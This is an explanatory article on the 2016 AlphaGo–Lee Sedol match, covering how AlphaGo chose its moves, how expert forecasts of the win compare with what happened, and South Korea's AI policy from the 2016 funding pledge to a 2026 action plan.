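# The Lee Sedol–AlphaGo match of 2016 as a landmark in AI history and in South Korean AI policy

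## What happened when Lee Sedol played AlphaGo?

Between 9 and 15 March 2016, the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go in Seoul. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, had built the program. Lee, a South Korean professional, was one of the strongest players in the world, and no program had beaten a player of his calibre on even terms before. DeepMind described the result as a milestone that came a decade earlier than many had predicted. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced a large investment in AI.

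### Why Go was hard for computers

Two people play Go, called baduk in Korean, on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They take turns placing a stone, black for one player and white for the other, on one of the 361 intersections. A stone stays on the board unless the opponent captures it by occupying every empty point next to it or its connected group. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Because Black moves first, White gets extra points as compensation, which were set at 7.5 in the Seoul match.

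Chess programs had long worked by looking ahead through moves and replies, scoring the resulting positions, and picking the move that led to the best score against the best defence. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored 200 million positions a second this way. Go has far too many positions for this method. The first player has 361 possible moves, compared with 20 in chess, and after one move by each side there are about 130,000 possible sequences, compared with 400. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2016) put Go's search space at more than a googol (10^100) times that of chess.

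Scoring positions was arguably the worse problem. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but Go stones are all alike, and whether a group will survive can depend on stones on the far side of the board. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, writes that nobody managed to find scoring rules that worked, and programs designed like chess programs stayed at a middling amateur level. Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006, removed the need for such rules. A program using it plays the game to the end many times with more or less random moves, uses the average result as the score, and runs more of these trials on the moves that are doing well. This method brought programs up to strong amateur level.

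### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. The policy network estimates the probability that each legal move will be played in a given position. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human players, using 28 million positions from strong players' games on an internet server. On a million other positions, it picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. DeepMind also trained a cruder policy on small local patterns. This policy matched the human move only 24% of the time, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the main network, which made it useful for playing out whole games.

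Imitation only teaches a program to play like the people in the database, so DeepMind had the main network play roughly 1.3 million games against versions of itself over a single day. The training rule made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. Without lookahead, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, according to Plaat, compared with 11% for the network trained only on human games.

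DeepMind then used the self-play games to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. It trained the network on 30 million positions, each labelled with the winner of the game. Because the labels did not include the winning margin, AlphaGo would pick a near-certain win by a point and a half over a likely win by twenty points. Several of its moves in Seoul looked slack to commentators for this reason.

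The search joins these parts. For every move *a* from a position *s*, the program stores the number of times it has tried the move, N(s, a), the policy network's probability for it, P(s, a), and the average result so far, Q(s, a). At each step down the tree it takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s) is the number of visits to the position and *c* sets how much the program explores. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) gives the general form of this rule, an estimated value plus a bonus. The bonus is large for moves that the policy network rates as likely, and it shrinks as the program tries them. AlphaGo used c = 5, which is high by the standards of earlier Go programs.

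As an invented example, suppose the program has visited the current position 100 times, and results run from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Move A has a probability of 0.40, 60 visits and an average of 0.20. Its bonus is 5 × 0.40 × 10 / 61, or about 0.33, which brings its total to 0.53. Move B has a probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average of 0.10, but its bonus is 0.50, which brings its total to 0.60. The simulation therefore follows B, even though A has the higher average.

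The program applies the same rule at each position below B, with the two sides taking turns, until it reaches a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree. Once a leaf has had enough visits, the program adds the moves that follow from it, with probabilities from the policy network. It evaluates the leaf in two ways. The value network gives an estimate *v*, and the fast policy plays the game out to a result *z*. The leaf's value is

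V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

and AlphaGo set λ to 0.5, which weights the two equally. If the value network gives 0.30 and the simulated game ends in a loss, V is −0.35. The program then goes back up the path and updates the counts and averages. B now has 5 visits and an average of 0.01, its total drops to about 0.43, and A is ahead again. After a great many such simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

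AlphaGo's search took its probabilities from the weaker network, which had only been trained to imitate human players. DeepMind guessed that human players consider a wider range of good moves, whereas the self-play network concentrated on a single best one. Plaat still finds the choice surprising and thinks it needs more explanation.

### Elo ratings and the match with Fan Hui

Players and programmers usually measure strength with the Elo rating, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

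E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other leading Go programs. DeepMind then invited Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, to its London office. Fan was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that runs up to nine. He and AlphaGo played in private from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo won 5–0, and Fan said of its play, "It seems like a wall." The match was the first in which a program beat a professional on a full board without a handicap.

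DeepMind announced this in January 2016, together with the coming match against Lee. Lee, who was about to turn 33, had been a professional since he was twelve, held the top rank of ninth dan and had won 18 international titles. There was no official world ranking, but many people considered him one of the four best players alive. He said he had heard the program was getting stronger, but he was confident of winning "at least this time", as AFP reported in *Game over?* (2016). He predicted a landslide. In Google's *8 years later*, he recalled thinking of the match as a casual experiment and expecting "an easy victory".

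The games against Fan were a poor guide to what Lee would face, because AlphaGo had clearly improved a great deal in the five months since. DeepMind later rated the October version at 3,144 Elo and the March version at 3,739. With a 595-point advantage, the newer version should win about 97 of 100 games against the older one, though that advantage may not carry over fully to games against humans.

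### The five games

Each side had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, placed the stones for AlphaGo. All five games ended in resignation.

| Game | Date (March 2016) | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
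| 3 | 12 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

Lee attacked hard in the first game, and AlphaGo held its own in the fighting. DeepMind's chief executive called the game neck and neck throughout in his running report, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). Lee resigned with almost half an hour left on his clock.

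The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to a white one on the right side, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and are usually reluctant to make one so far from the edge because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Many spectators thought Huang had put the stone in the wrong place. Lee had gone out to smoke, and when he came back he took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

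That figure was probably the policy network's probability for the move. If so, the selection rule would have favored the move very little, with a bonus of only 0.05 even after 10,000 visits to the position. The search would have chosen it because of good results further down the tree. This fits the account of Fan Hui, who looked at the program's data after the match and found that AlphaGo had predicted something else a few moves earlier.

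It is less clear that move 37 won the game. Plaat writes that it changed the course of play, but An Younggil, an eighth-dan professional, thought Lee's answer was exquisite and that the lead changed hands several times afterwards. Lee felt that he had never been ahead. "Today I'm quite speechless," he told the press conference, as quoted in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He now hoped to win at least one game.

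Lee lost the third game, and with it the match. He opened strongly and later started a large fight over a ko, a position in which the players could recapture the same point forever if the rules did not make them play elsewhere first. Some people had wondered whether AlphaGo could handle such fights. It won this one with more than eight minutes of its main time left.

In game four AlphaGo was doing well until Lee's 78th move, a white stone wedged between black ones in the centre. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, and it never recovered. Google put the odds of Lee's move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. Huang explained a few months later that AlphaGo's networks had not rated the move as likely, so the search had not found a good reply by the time Lee played it. He said the team had since fixed the fault. Programs of this design are naturally prone to it, because the probabilities that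 keep them from searching hopeless moves can also steer the search away from a rare good one.

Lee had won with White, and he asked to take Black in the last game because he thought a win with Black would be worth more. DeepMind agreed. AlphaGo made what looked like another error at move 48, but the game stayed close for a long time, and Lee resigned after 280 moves. A score of 4–1 corresponds to an Elo lead of about 240 points, though five games are far too few to estimate it precisely. DeepMind gave the $1 million prize to charities and Go organisations, and Lee received $170,000.

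Nobody seems to have a good figure for the total audience. Google reported that tens of millions of people watched live streams in China. It also reported 200 million page views for the match's hashtag on Weibo, the Chinese social network, but one person can account for many views. In South Korea, sales of Go boards jumped.

### The later versions

At the turn of 2017 DeepMind entered a stronger version, Master, on Go servers under a pseudonym, and it won all 60 of its games against professionals, most of them very fast. In May 2017 Master beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in Wuzhen, and DeepMind retired the program from competition. That October Google DeepMind (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only by playing itself, without human games. It used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and its search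 did not play simulated games to the end. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee, which had trained for months. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, it beat that version 100–0. AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against Master, close to the 87 expected from its final Elo rating, which was 327 points higher.

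## Did the win come ten years earlier than experts expected?

The claim is partly right. Some well-informed people thought in 2014 that a win over a top professional was about ten years away, and a few expected it to take much longer. But most of these forecasts were casual guesses, nobody had run a rigorous poll of experts, and some researchers expected the win within about five years. The measured progress of earlier programs suggests that AlphaGo came between two and ten years early. Many forecasters also seem to have assumed, mostly without saying so, that small teams with modest computers would keep doing the work.

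### Where the ten years came from

DeepMind used the ten-year figure for two different wins. In January 2016, Silver, Huang and colleagues introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, which described beating a professional on a full board as "previously thought to be at least a decade away". That professional was Fan Hui. When Hassabis wrote in March that the milestone had come a decade early, he meant the win over Lee.

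Beating a professional like Fan is very different from beating Lee. CNRS News, a French science magazine, put Fan around 600th or 700th in the world and reported that DeepMind's engineers thought the program he faced would have lost to Lee. Anyone who believed in 2015 that beating a professional was ten years away should have expected a win over Lee to take even longer.

The best-known forecast of ten years came from Rémi Coulom, the French programmer who introduced Monte Carlo tree search to Go. In spring 2014 his program Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a leading Japanese professional, with four handicap stones, which the weaker side places on the board before play. A reporter asked him afterwards when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom said maybe ten years, but he offered no calculation and added that he did not like to make predictions. Wired published the exchange on 12 May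 2014, with a warning that ten years might prove too optimistic. Oremus (2016) recalled this in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, after the Fan Hui result.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or amateur rank, a year. At that rate, he thought, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade.

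In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match, recalled that Go players had felt professional level was "another 10 years or so" away. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected AI to crack Go in the next decade, and Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers had not expected it so soon. All three spoke after the announcement, so their statements are weaker evidence than a dated forecast.

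Some people expected a longer wait. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had correctly predicted that a program would first win a match against the world chess champion in 1997. He had been telling people to wait until about 2035 for the same result in Go. Strong Go players often cannot explain why one position is better than another, and Levy did not see how programmers could make rapid progress without extracting this knowledge. AlphaGo got around the problem by learning from the players' moves. A month before the Seoul match, Levy admitted his mistake in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* and said he had not foreseen that Hassabis would take up Go.

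The most pessimistic guess came from the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years, maybe longer, for a computer to beat humans at Go. He seems to have been judging from how badly the programs of the day played. But *Re: Computers and games* (Finney, 1997) reports that in August of that year, players of an online betting game called the Foresight Exchange gave about a 60% chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. Finney took this to mean that the players did not expect it soon, but in hindsight the odds look rather good.

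### Forecasts that came closer

In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and projected that programs would overtake the best humans in 2015, one year before the Seoul match. He may have been a little lucky, because progress slowed soon afterwards, and the same extrapolation in 2014 would probably have given a later date.

Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook solved draughts, changed his mind over the preceding decade. He had once thought no computer would beat the top Go players in his lifetime, but by 2014 he found it plausible that one soon would, as he said in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*. He had some evidence for this, since in 2009 Fuego, a program from his university, had beaten a world-class professional without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board.

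At a conference in early 2015, Michael Bowling, who had led work on a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, predicted that Go programs would become superhuman within five years. Around the same time, a gathering of game AI experts generally agreed that Google or another large company could speed up progress with a concerted effort.

Forecasters had also erred by expecting progress in computer Go too early. In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts when a program would reach the first amateur dan rank and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher of about first-dan strength, thought the answers too optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Tromp won the bet in 2010 by beating the program Many Faces of Go 4–0, but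 lost 3–1 in January 2012 to Zen19, a version of the program Zen.

On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) opened a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether a program would beat a professional in 2016. The forecast rose from 30% to 90% after the news about Fan Hui, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). It stayed below 100% because of some debate over whether the match with Fan was official enough to count.

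The earlier figure matters more here. A 30% chance in a single year is higher than one would expect from people who think a win is a decade away. If the chance were 30% every year, the probability of a win within two years would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. By then, though, both Google and Facebook were working on Go, which the forecasters of 2014 could not have known.

Whether AlphaGo would beat Lee was a harder question, and experts disagreed. Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and pointed out that Deep Blue took eight years to go from regularly beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. He still thought a program could beat the top players within a year or two. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Ke Jie predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1.

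This was fairly reasonable given the evidence they had. Fan had won two of five informal games against AlphaGo, which were played with less time per move. People outside DeepMind also had no good way to tell how much the program had improved since October.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, were just as divided. One "superforecaster" with an excellent record gave AlphaGo 8%, while others gave it 60% or more. Another user asked whether the 8% meant accepting a bet on Lee at odds of 3:2. The superforecaster agreed that the bet would be obviously worth taking but would not make it, and said that the 8% was partly a matter of playing the site's game. A third user doubted that AlphaGo would reach Lee's level soon, and put the chance that Lee would win every game at 65–75%.

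Crowd forecasts were more accurate than these individuals' predictions. On 8 March, the day before the first game, Good Judgment Open's combined forecast gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning and Metaculus gave it 64%. The result surprised many Go players, but anyone following the public forecasts in the month before the match would have considered AlphaGo the favourite.

### What the earlier trend implied

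The best record of progress before AlphaGo is in Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a study of how fast programs had improved at tasks ranging from chess to factoring large numbers. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. One stone is worth roughly one amateur rank.

The data were patchy. For the 1990s, Grace used a competition in which the winning program played talented teenagers, with prizes for winning at ever smaller handicaps. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but in another period it did not fall for three years. Later figures come from KGS, an internet Go server where programs played enough people to get reliable ratings. Zen19 rose from 1 dan on KGS in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012, slightly faster than the long-run rate.

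Crazy Stone beat Yoda with a four-stone handicap in spring 2014. If four stones was the whole gap between the best programs and the best humans, and programs gained one stone a year, they would have drawn level in 2018. But four stones is probably too small an estimate, because it rests on very few games, Zen lost to Yoda at the same event, and Lee may have been stronger than Yoda, who was past his best years. The rate is also uncertain, since Schaeffer and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that progress had slowed over the past few years. The table shows when programs would have drawn level if the gap was six stones, or if they improved at half the rate.

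| Gap in 2014 | One stone a year | Half a stone a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 stones | 2018 | 2022 |
| 6 stones | 2020 | 2026 |

AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee came two years early on the most favourable assumptions and ten years early on the least favourable. The ten-year figure assumes both a wide gap in ranks and a slow rate of improvement. Bostrom's figures imply a gap of about ten ranks, which is hard to reconcile with a program that could already beat professionals when given a four-stone handicap.

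Forecasts also depend heavily on the method of extrapolation. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Bob Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, estimated when a program would beat any professional at all, assuming no further improvement in Monte Carlo methods. He got 32 years, which he found surprisingly long because ten years seemed intuitively reasonable to him. He guessed that better algorithms might take a decade off the estimate, but they evidently took off much more.

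Go programs were also improving faster by the time DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Two researchers at Facebook had added neural networks to their own program, which climbed two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen, which reportedly used neural networks too, briefly played at around 7 dan in January 2016. AlphaGo was still well ahead of both, but redoing the extrapolation that month would have given an earlier date than Coulom's or Bostrom's.

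### Computing power and effort

DeepMind ran AlphaGo on machines of very different sizes, and the effect was large. The weakest setup it reported played at about 2,200 Elo. The largest used 1,920 CPUs, or ordinary processors, and 280 GPUs, the graphics chips that run neural networks quickly, and it played at well over 3,000. Hardware alone accounted for the difference, which is roughly the distance from a good amateur to a professional. With a gap of 800 points, the Elo formula gives the stronger side an expected score of

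E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

so the large version should win about 99 games in 100 against the small one.

Earlier Go programs had also gained from faster computers. Grace found that each doubling of computing power added around 100 Elo points, though less at higher levels of play, and that hardware could account for about half of all progress in computer Go. At 100 points per doubling, a gain of 800 points takes eight doublings, or 256 times the computing power.

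No previous Go program was reported to have used nearly this much computing power. Crazy Stone and Zen competed in 2014 on machines with 64 processor cores. If one of AlphaGo's CPUs counts as one core, the largest AlphaGo had 30 times as many, or about five doublings, before counting any of the GPUs. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a small team would have had to wait about ten years to get that much power without spending more. By this rough estimate, the win came earlier than expected mostly because DeepMind could spend more on hardware.

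But hardware alone does not explain AlphaGo's strength. In Coulom's 2014 tournament, programs running on 64 cores beat entrants that used supercomputers with 2,048 cores, which is why Go programmers at the time thought that processing power would matter little. AlphaGo was also far ahead of other programs without its cluster. Silver and Hassabis reported that it won 499 of 500 games on a single machine. That corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, more than the 800 or so that separated AlphaGo's smallest and largest setups. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single loss, and DeepMind's comparison left out the newest neural network programs. Still, the networks clearly accounted for much of AlphaGo's strength, and a bigger computer would not have made Crazy Stone as strong.

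The contributions of better algorithms and faster hardware are hard to separate because each depended on the other. AlphaGo's networks made good use of extra hardware, and ten or twenty years earlier the same algorithms would probably not have reached superhuman play because computers were too slow.

DeepMind also put far more people on the problem. Grace listed the main Go programs of 2013 and found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of them. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who already had substantial experience with computer Go. The project was closer in scale to Deep Blue than to any earlier Go program.

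Coulom was not asked what would happen if one of the world's richest companies took up the problem. Bostrom made his forecast conditional on the existing rate of improvement, so AlphaGo did not strictly prove him wrong. If Go had remained a project for people like Coulom, ten years might have been a fair guess, though there is no way to check that now. Still, a forecast of when something will happen should allow for the chance that somebody will spend a lot of money on it, as IBM had already done for chess.

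Later surveys were more careful about at least one condition, the amount of training. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and several colleagues asked AI researchers when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as a human plays. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, far more than the roughly 180,000 a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years.

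## What did South Korea's government do after the match, and what came of it?

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, the South Korean government promised to spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI by 2020. Only about a quarter of this was new money. The match made the government's AI policy bigger and much more visible, but probably didn't start it, because state researchers had been working on AI policy since the previous summer. The research institute at the centre of the plan seems to have ended up as a very small company. Later governments spent far more on AI and mostly gave other reasons for it.

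### The AlphaGo shock

South Koreans call the reaction to Lee's defeat the AlphaGo shock. In the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, the Go correspondent of the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo described the mood after one of the losses: "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol." The article also quotes a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI. The general public learned the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" from the match, according to Sung and Hwang's *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (2017). The World Economic Forum had popularised the term in January 2016, and South Korean governments later used it as a label for their policies on AI, data and automation.

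Many people worried about the economy as well as Go. On 14 March, between the fourth and fifth games, the Hyundai Research Institute, a private think tank, published *AI시대, 한국의 현주소는?* (2016), a review of the country's AI industry. The trade daily ETNews wrote of an "AI syndrome". Critics had pointed out that the state's AI budget was less than a tenth of what the United States or Japan spent, and ministries were announcing investment plans one after another.

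President Park Geun-hye presented the main plan on the 17th. She called Korean society "ironically lucky", because the AlphaGo shock had shown it how much AI mattered "before it is too late", as quoted in Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. The government hoped companies would add 2.5 trillion won to the trillion won of public money. It also wanted large firms to set up a joint research institute and pay about 3 billion won (roughly $2.6 million) each. The participants included Samsung, LG Electronics, Naver and Hyundai Motor.

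### How much of the money was new

The trillion won covered the five years from 2016 to 2020, and the government had already budgeted 138.8 billion of it for 2016. This left 861.2 billion for the other four years, or about 215 billion a year, 55% more than in 2016.

Even this overstates the change, because AI spending was already rising. Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the state institute that evaluates public research spending, projected the existing trend in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper on setting priorities for the new money. The projection rises from 135.2 billion won in 2016, slightly less than the government's own figure, to 166.4 billion in 2020, for a five-year total of 744.1 billion. The plan therefore added about 256 billion won ($220 million), raising spending for 2017–2020 about 42% above the trend.

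The same paper shows what the government was counting as AI:

| Field | 2016 budget (billion won) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Brain science and engineering | 47.6 | 35% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 23.8 | 18% |
| Computer vision | 10.8 | 8% |
| Language | 4.2 | 3% |
| Machine learning | 2.9 | 2% |

Machine learning, which produced AlphaGo's policy and value networks, got about $2.5 million, a sixteenth of what the country spent on brain science. Some of the work on vision and language probably used machine learning too, so the real figure may be higher. The experts surveyed for the paper rated it the most important of six core AI technologies, and Lee Dong-wook recommended putting much of the extra money there. The need to spend more on machine learning was arguably a more useful lesson from the match than the need for a bigger total budget.

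On 10 August the government added a national AI project worth 768 billion won, one of nine national research projects that also covered self-driving cars, new medicines and fine dust. The nine would get 1.6 trillion won of public money over ten years and another 615 billion from companies, according to Netmanias' *South Korea to invest $1.46 billion...* (2016). AI's share was 48% of the public total if the 768 billion was all public money, or 35% of the combined total if it included company money. Either share is large for one project in nine, but over ten years the sum would come to only about 77 billion won a year.

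Adding the August figure to the March one may count some research twice, because the two periods overlap. Ministries and companies were also competing hard for the new funds, and Lee Dong-wook reported that some of them were presenting existing projects as AI. Official totals from after the match therefore probably overstate the increase in state-funded AI research.

### What was already under way

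Much of the groundwork for the government's March strategy predated the match, and the government could hardly have written a five-year strategy in two days. However, it presented the strategy as a response to the interest the match had stirred up.

On 19 August 2015, almost seven weeks before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the state electronics institute ETRI began a study of AI competitiveness for the presidential science advisory council. In *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안*, delivered on 16 December, Oh, Yoon and colleagues (2015) found that South Korea invested little in AI and had no national system for supporting it, while the United States, the European Union and Japan were investing heavily. They recommended forming a committee to coordinate the ministries' separate research plans, giving small companies computing power and software tools, and providing quick, concentrated support for self-driving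 cars, medical AI and digital assistants.

One of the contributors, Kim Byung-woon, submitted a journal article with similar proposals on 15 February 2016, three weeks before the first game. *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언* called for better coordination, long-term basic research, a platform to help companies commercialise AI, and more training. So the idea that South Korea was falling behind in AI, and several of the remedies, predated the match.

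In hindsight, the ETRI team was wrong to expect the next breakthrough to come from computers modelled on the brain. They wanted long-term research like the American and European brain projects. AlphaGo was a strong hint that neural networks only loosely resembling the brain could achieve a great deal when trained on large amounts of data.

The match probably led the government to fund the proposals sooner and with more money. The extra 256 billion won is a reasonable upper limit for the match's effect on the March plan's spending, since the government might have raised the budget somewhat anyway. The effect on publicity was surely much larger, because an advisory report on AI would not normally have led to a presidential speech that made international news.

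In May 2016 a committee under the prime minister also added the "intelligent information industry" to the government's technology strategy and proposed using AI at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, ETNews reported. On 27 December the ministries published a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society", with the Fourth Industrial Revolution in its title.

The match's effect on private spending is harder to determine. In SPRI's 2017 survey, *국내 지능정보산업 실태에 대한 연구*, small and medium-sized AI software companies generally reported that they had raised their research spending over the past year. But only 35 of the 108 companies replied, and those most interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) found that private investment in South Korean AI companies had been growing almost every year since 2014,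 so some of the growth after the match would have happened without it.

### A useful warning or a convenient one?

Park believed the defeat had warned the country in time. The budget figures give this some support, since the state was spending very little on the methods AlphaGo had just used to beat Lee.

In *Promoting the ICT Industry for the future with fears from the past*, Jongheon Kim (2021) studied policy documents and media coverage to explain why talk of the Fourth Industrial Revolution became so central to technology policy in South Korea but not in other developed countries. Kim argues that political and business elites promoted the idea on purpose, and that it gave them a new reason to support the information and communications technology (ICT) industry and helped them justify deregulation.

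According to Kim, they did this by combining the hope that technology would make South Korea a fully developed country, as state-led industrialisation had promised for decades, with the fear that a country that missed a technological revolution could be colonised again, as Korea had been by Japan. This made measures that favoured industry look like a matter of national survival.

The timing of the deregulation proposals fits this account fairly well. In December 2015, before the match, Oh and colleagues had already suggested "negative" regulation, under which companies may do anything the law does not expressly forbid. The shock of AlphaGo's win made the idea easier to promote. Later governments let companies in selected high-tech industries try out products under looser rules, on the principle "approve first, regulate later". When the government issued ethical standards for AI in 2020, it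 made them voluntary and said it wanted to avoid holding back research and industry.

But Kim's argument is about how elites used the idea, and they could have used it this way even if the warning was correct. Whether the policies were good depends on other questions, such as whether regulation was what held AI companies back. Kim Jin-hyung, who ran the new research institute, thought it was a large part of the problem. In *인공지능 시대에 대응하는 소프트웨어정책연구소의 역할*, slides from April 2019, he called South Korea a "kingdom of regulation" and cited an estimate that about 41 of the world's 100 best-funded start-up business models could not operate there. This suggests that the demand for deregulation was more than an excuse, though it doesn't show that the rules were bad, since some of them presumably protected people.

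### Industry, universities and the fate of AIRI

Some academics complained in 2016 that the new money was going to industry rather than universities, according to a Nature report quoted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*.

The state was already putting about 88% of its spending on AI research projects into basic research and early-stage technology, though this figure doesn't show who did the work. The complaint therefore makes most sense as an objection to where the additional money was going, and especially to an institute run by large companies.

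There was a reasonable case for relying on companies. South Korean governments had steered money into chosen industries since the 1960s while pushing the big family-run conglomerates to invest in research, and the country had become a leader in chips, electronics and industrial robots. Oh and colleagues wanted to build on industries that were already competitive, such as cars and phones. A company had built AlphaGo, using far more hardware than a university group could usually afford. But AlphaGo used a search method that individuals and university groups had spent a decade developing, and companies needed universities to train the AI researchers they hired.

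The institute, AIRI, opened in October 2016, and its record is thin. By 2019 its director, Kim Jin-hyung, was warning that South Korea had only about 1% of the world's AI specialists and needed to think about why it was investing in AI and where to concentrate. He also noted that the country's big companies were building research centres abroad. Samsung had them in six countries, Naver had one in Europe and LG had one in Canada. All three had backed AIRI, but a contribution of 3 billion won was small for companies of their size, and they evidently did not see the institute as a substitute for their own laboratories.

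An undated entry in the start-up database BounceWatch, *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, lists the institute as a company with 14 employees that works on AI for finance and on conversational AI characters. Such databases are often out of date, so the headcount may be wrong. But if it is even roughly right, AIRI did not become the national centre the government had announced.

In 2024 the government chose a consortium of KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University and POSTECH for its national AI research hub, which more or less gave the academics who had complained in 2016 what they wanted. It promised the consortium 36 billion won of state money through 2028, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI G3 Leap*. Twelve companies paying 3 billion won each would have given AIRI the same amount. The National AI Research Lab opened in Seoul that October with a combined planned investment of 94.6 billion won, according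 to The Korea Times' *Korea opens nat'l AI research lab to boost AI competitiveness* (2024).

### From AlphaGo to the "top three"

Park's successor, Moon Jae-in, kept the Fourth Industrial Revolution label but justified the policy differently, as a response to slow growth and social problems. His government's plan cites central bank estimates that the economy's potential growth rate had fallen from 3.7% a year in 2006–2010 to 2.8% in 2016–2020, and names youth unemployment as a pressing concern.

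South Korea released its first full national AI strategy in December 2019, aiming to rise from tenth to third place in a world ranking of digital competitiveness by 2030. In 2020 the Digital New Deal redirected state funds to AI research and promised a "data dam", a large store of public data that companies could use to train AI systems. By 2023, ten leading universities had state-funded graduate programmes in AI. A history of South Korean AI policy by the government's information society agency (NIA, 2025) begins with the 2019 strategy, not the match.

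President Yoon Suk-yeol also aimed for third place in AI, and in April 2024 he pledged 9.4 trillion won for AI and AI chips by 2027. At the first meeting of his presidential AI committee, companies then promised to invest 65 trillion won, according to Sarah Kim's *Korean companies pledge to invest 65 trillion won in AI*. Yoon's pledge was more than nine times the size of Park's, although it included chips and hers did not. That same year, the government cut its total research budget by 9.4%, or about 2.7 trillion won, to 26.5 trillion. The cut was nearly three times the size of the five-year AI plan of 2016. The budget recovered to 29.6 trillion in 2025, and the government planned 35.3 trillion for 2026, according to the University of Seoul's *2026년도 R&D 예산 규모 및 전략* (2025).

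In February 2025 the presidential committee approved a plan for more computing power, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안*, and justified it by the sensation around DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had surprised the industry a month earlier. The committee said South Korea had far too little computing power to develop high-performance models, lacked top researchers, and was still more than a year behind the United States, a diagnosis that would have sounded familiar in 2016. Much like AlphaGo, DeepSeek seems to have been a foreign success that made existing plans look urgent.

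President Lee Jae-myung's government set up a new AI strategy committee in September 2025. The committee had a draft plan after about a hundred meetings in three months, and the final version, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), came out the following February. The plan covers 2026 to 2028 and aims to make South Korea one of the top three AI powers through better computing infrastructure, home-grown models and wider use of AI in industry, government and defence. The committee cited as background the need to revive growth and the AI plans that the United States and China had published in July 2025.

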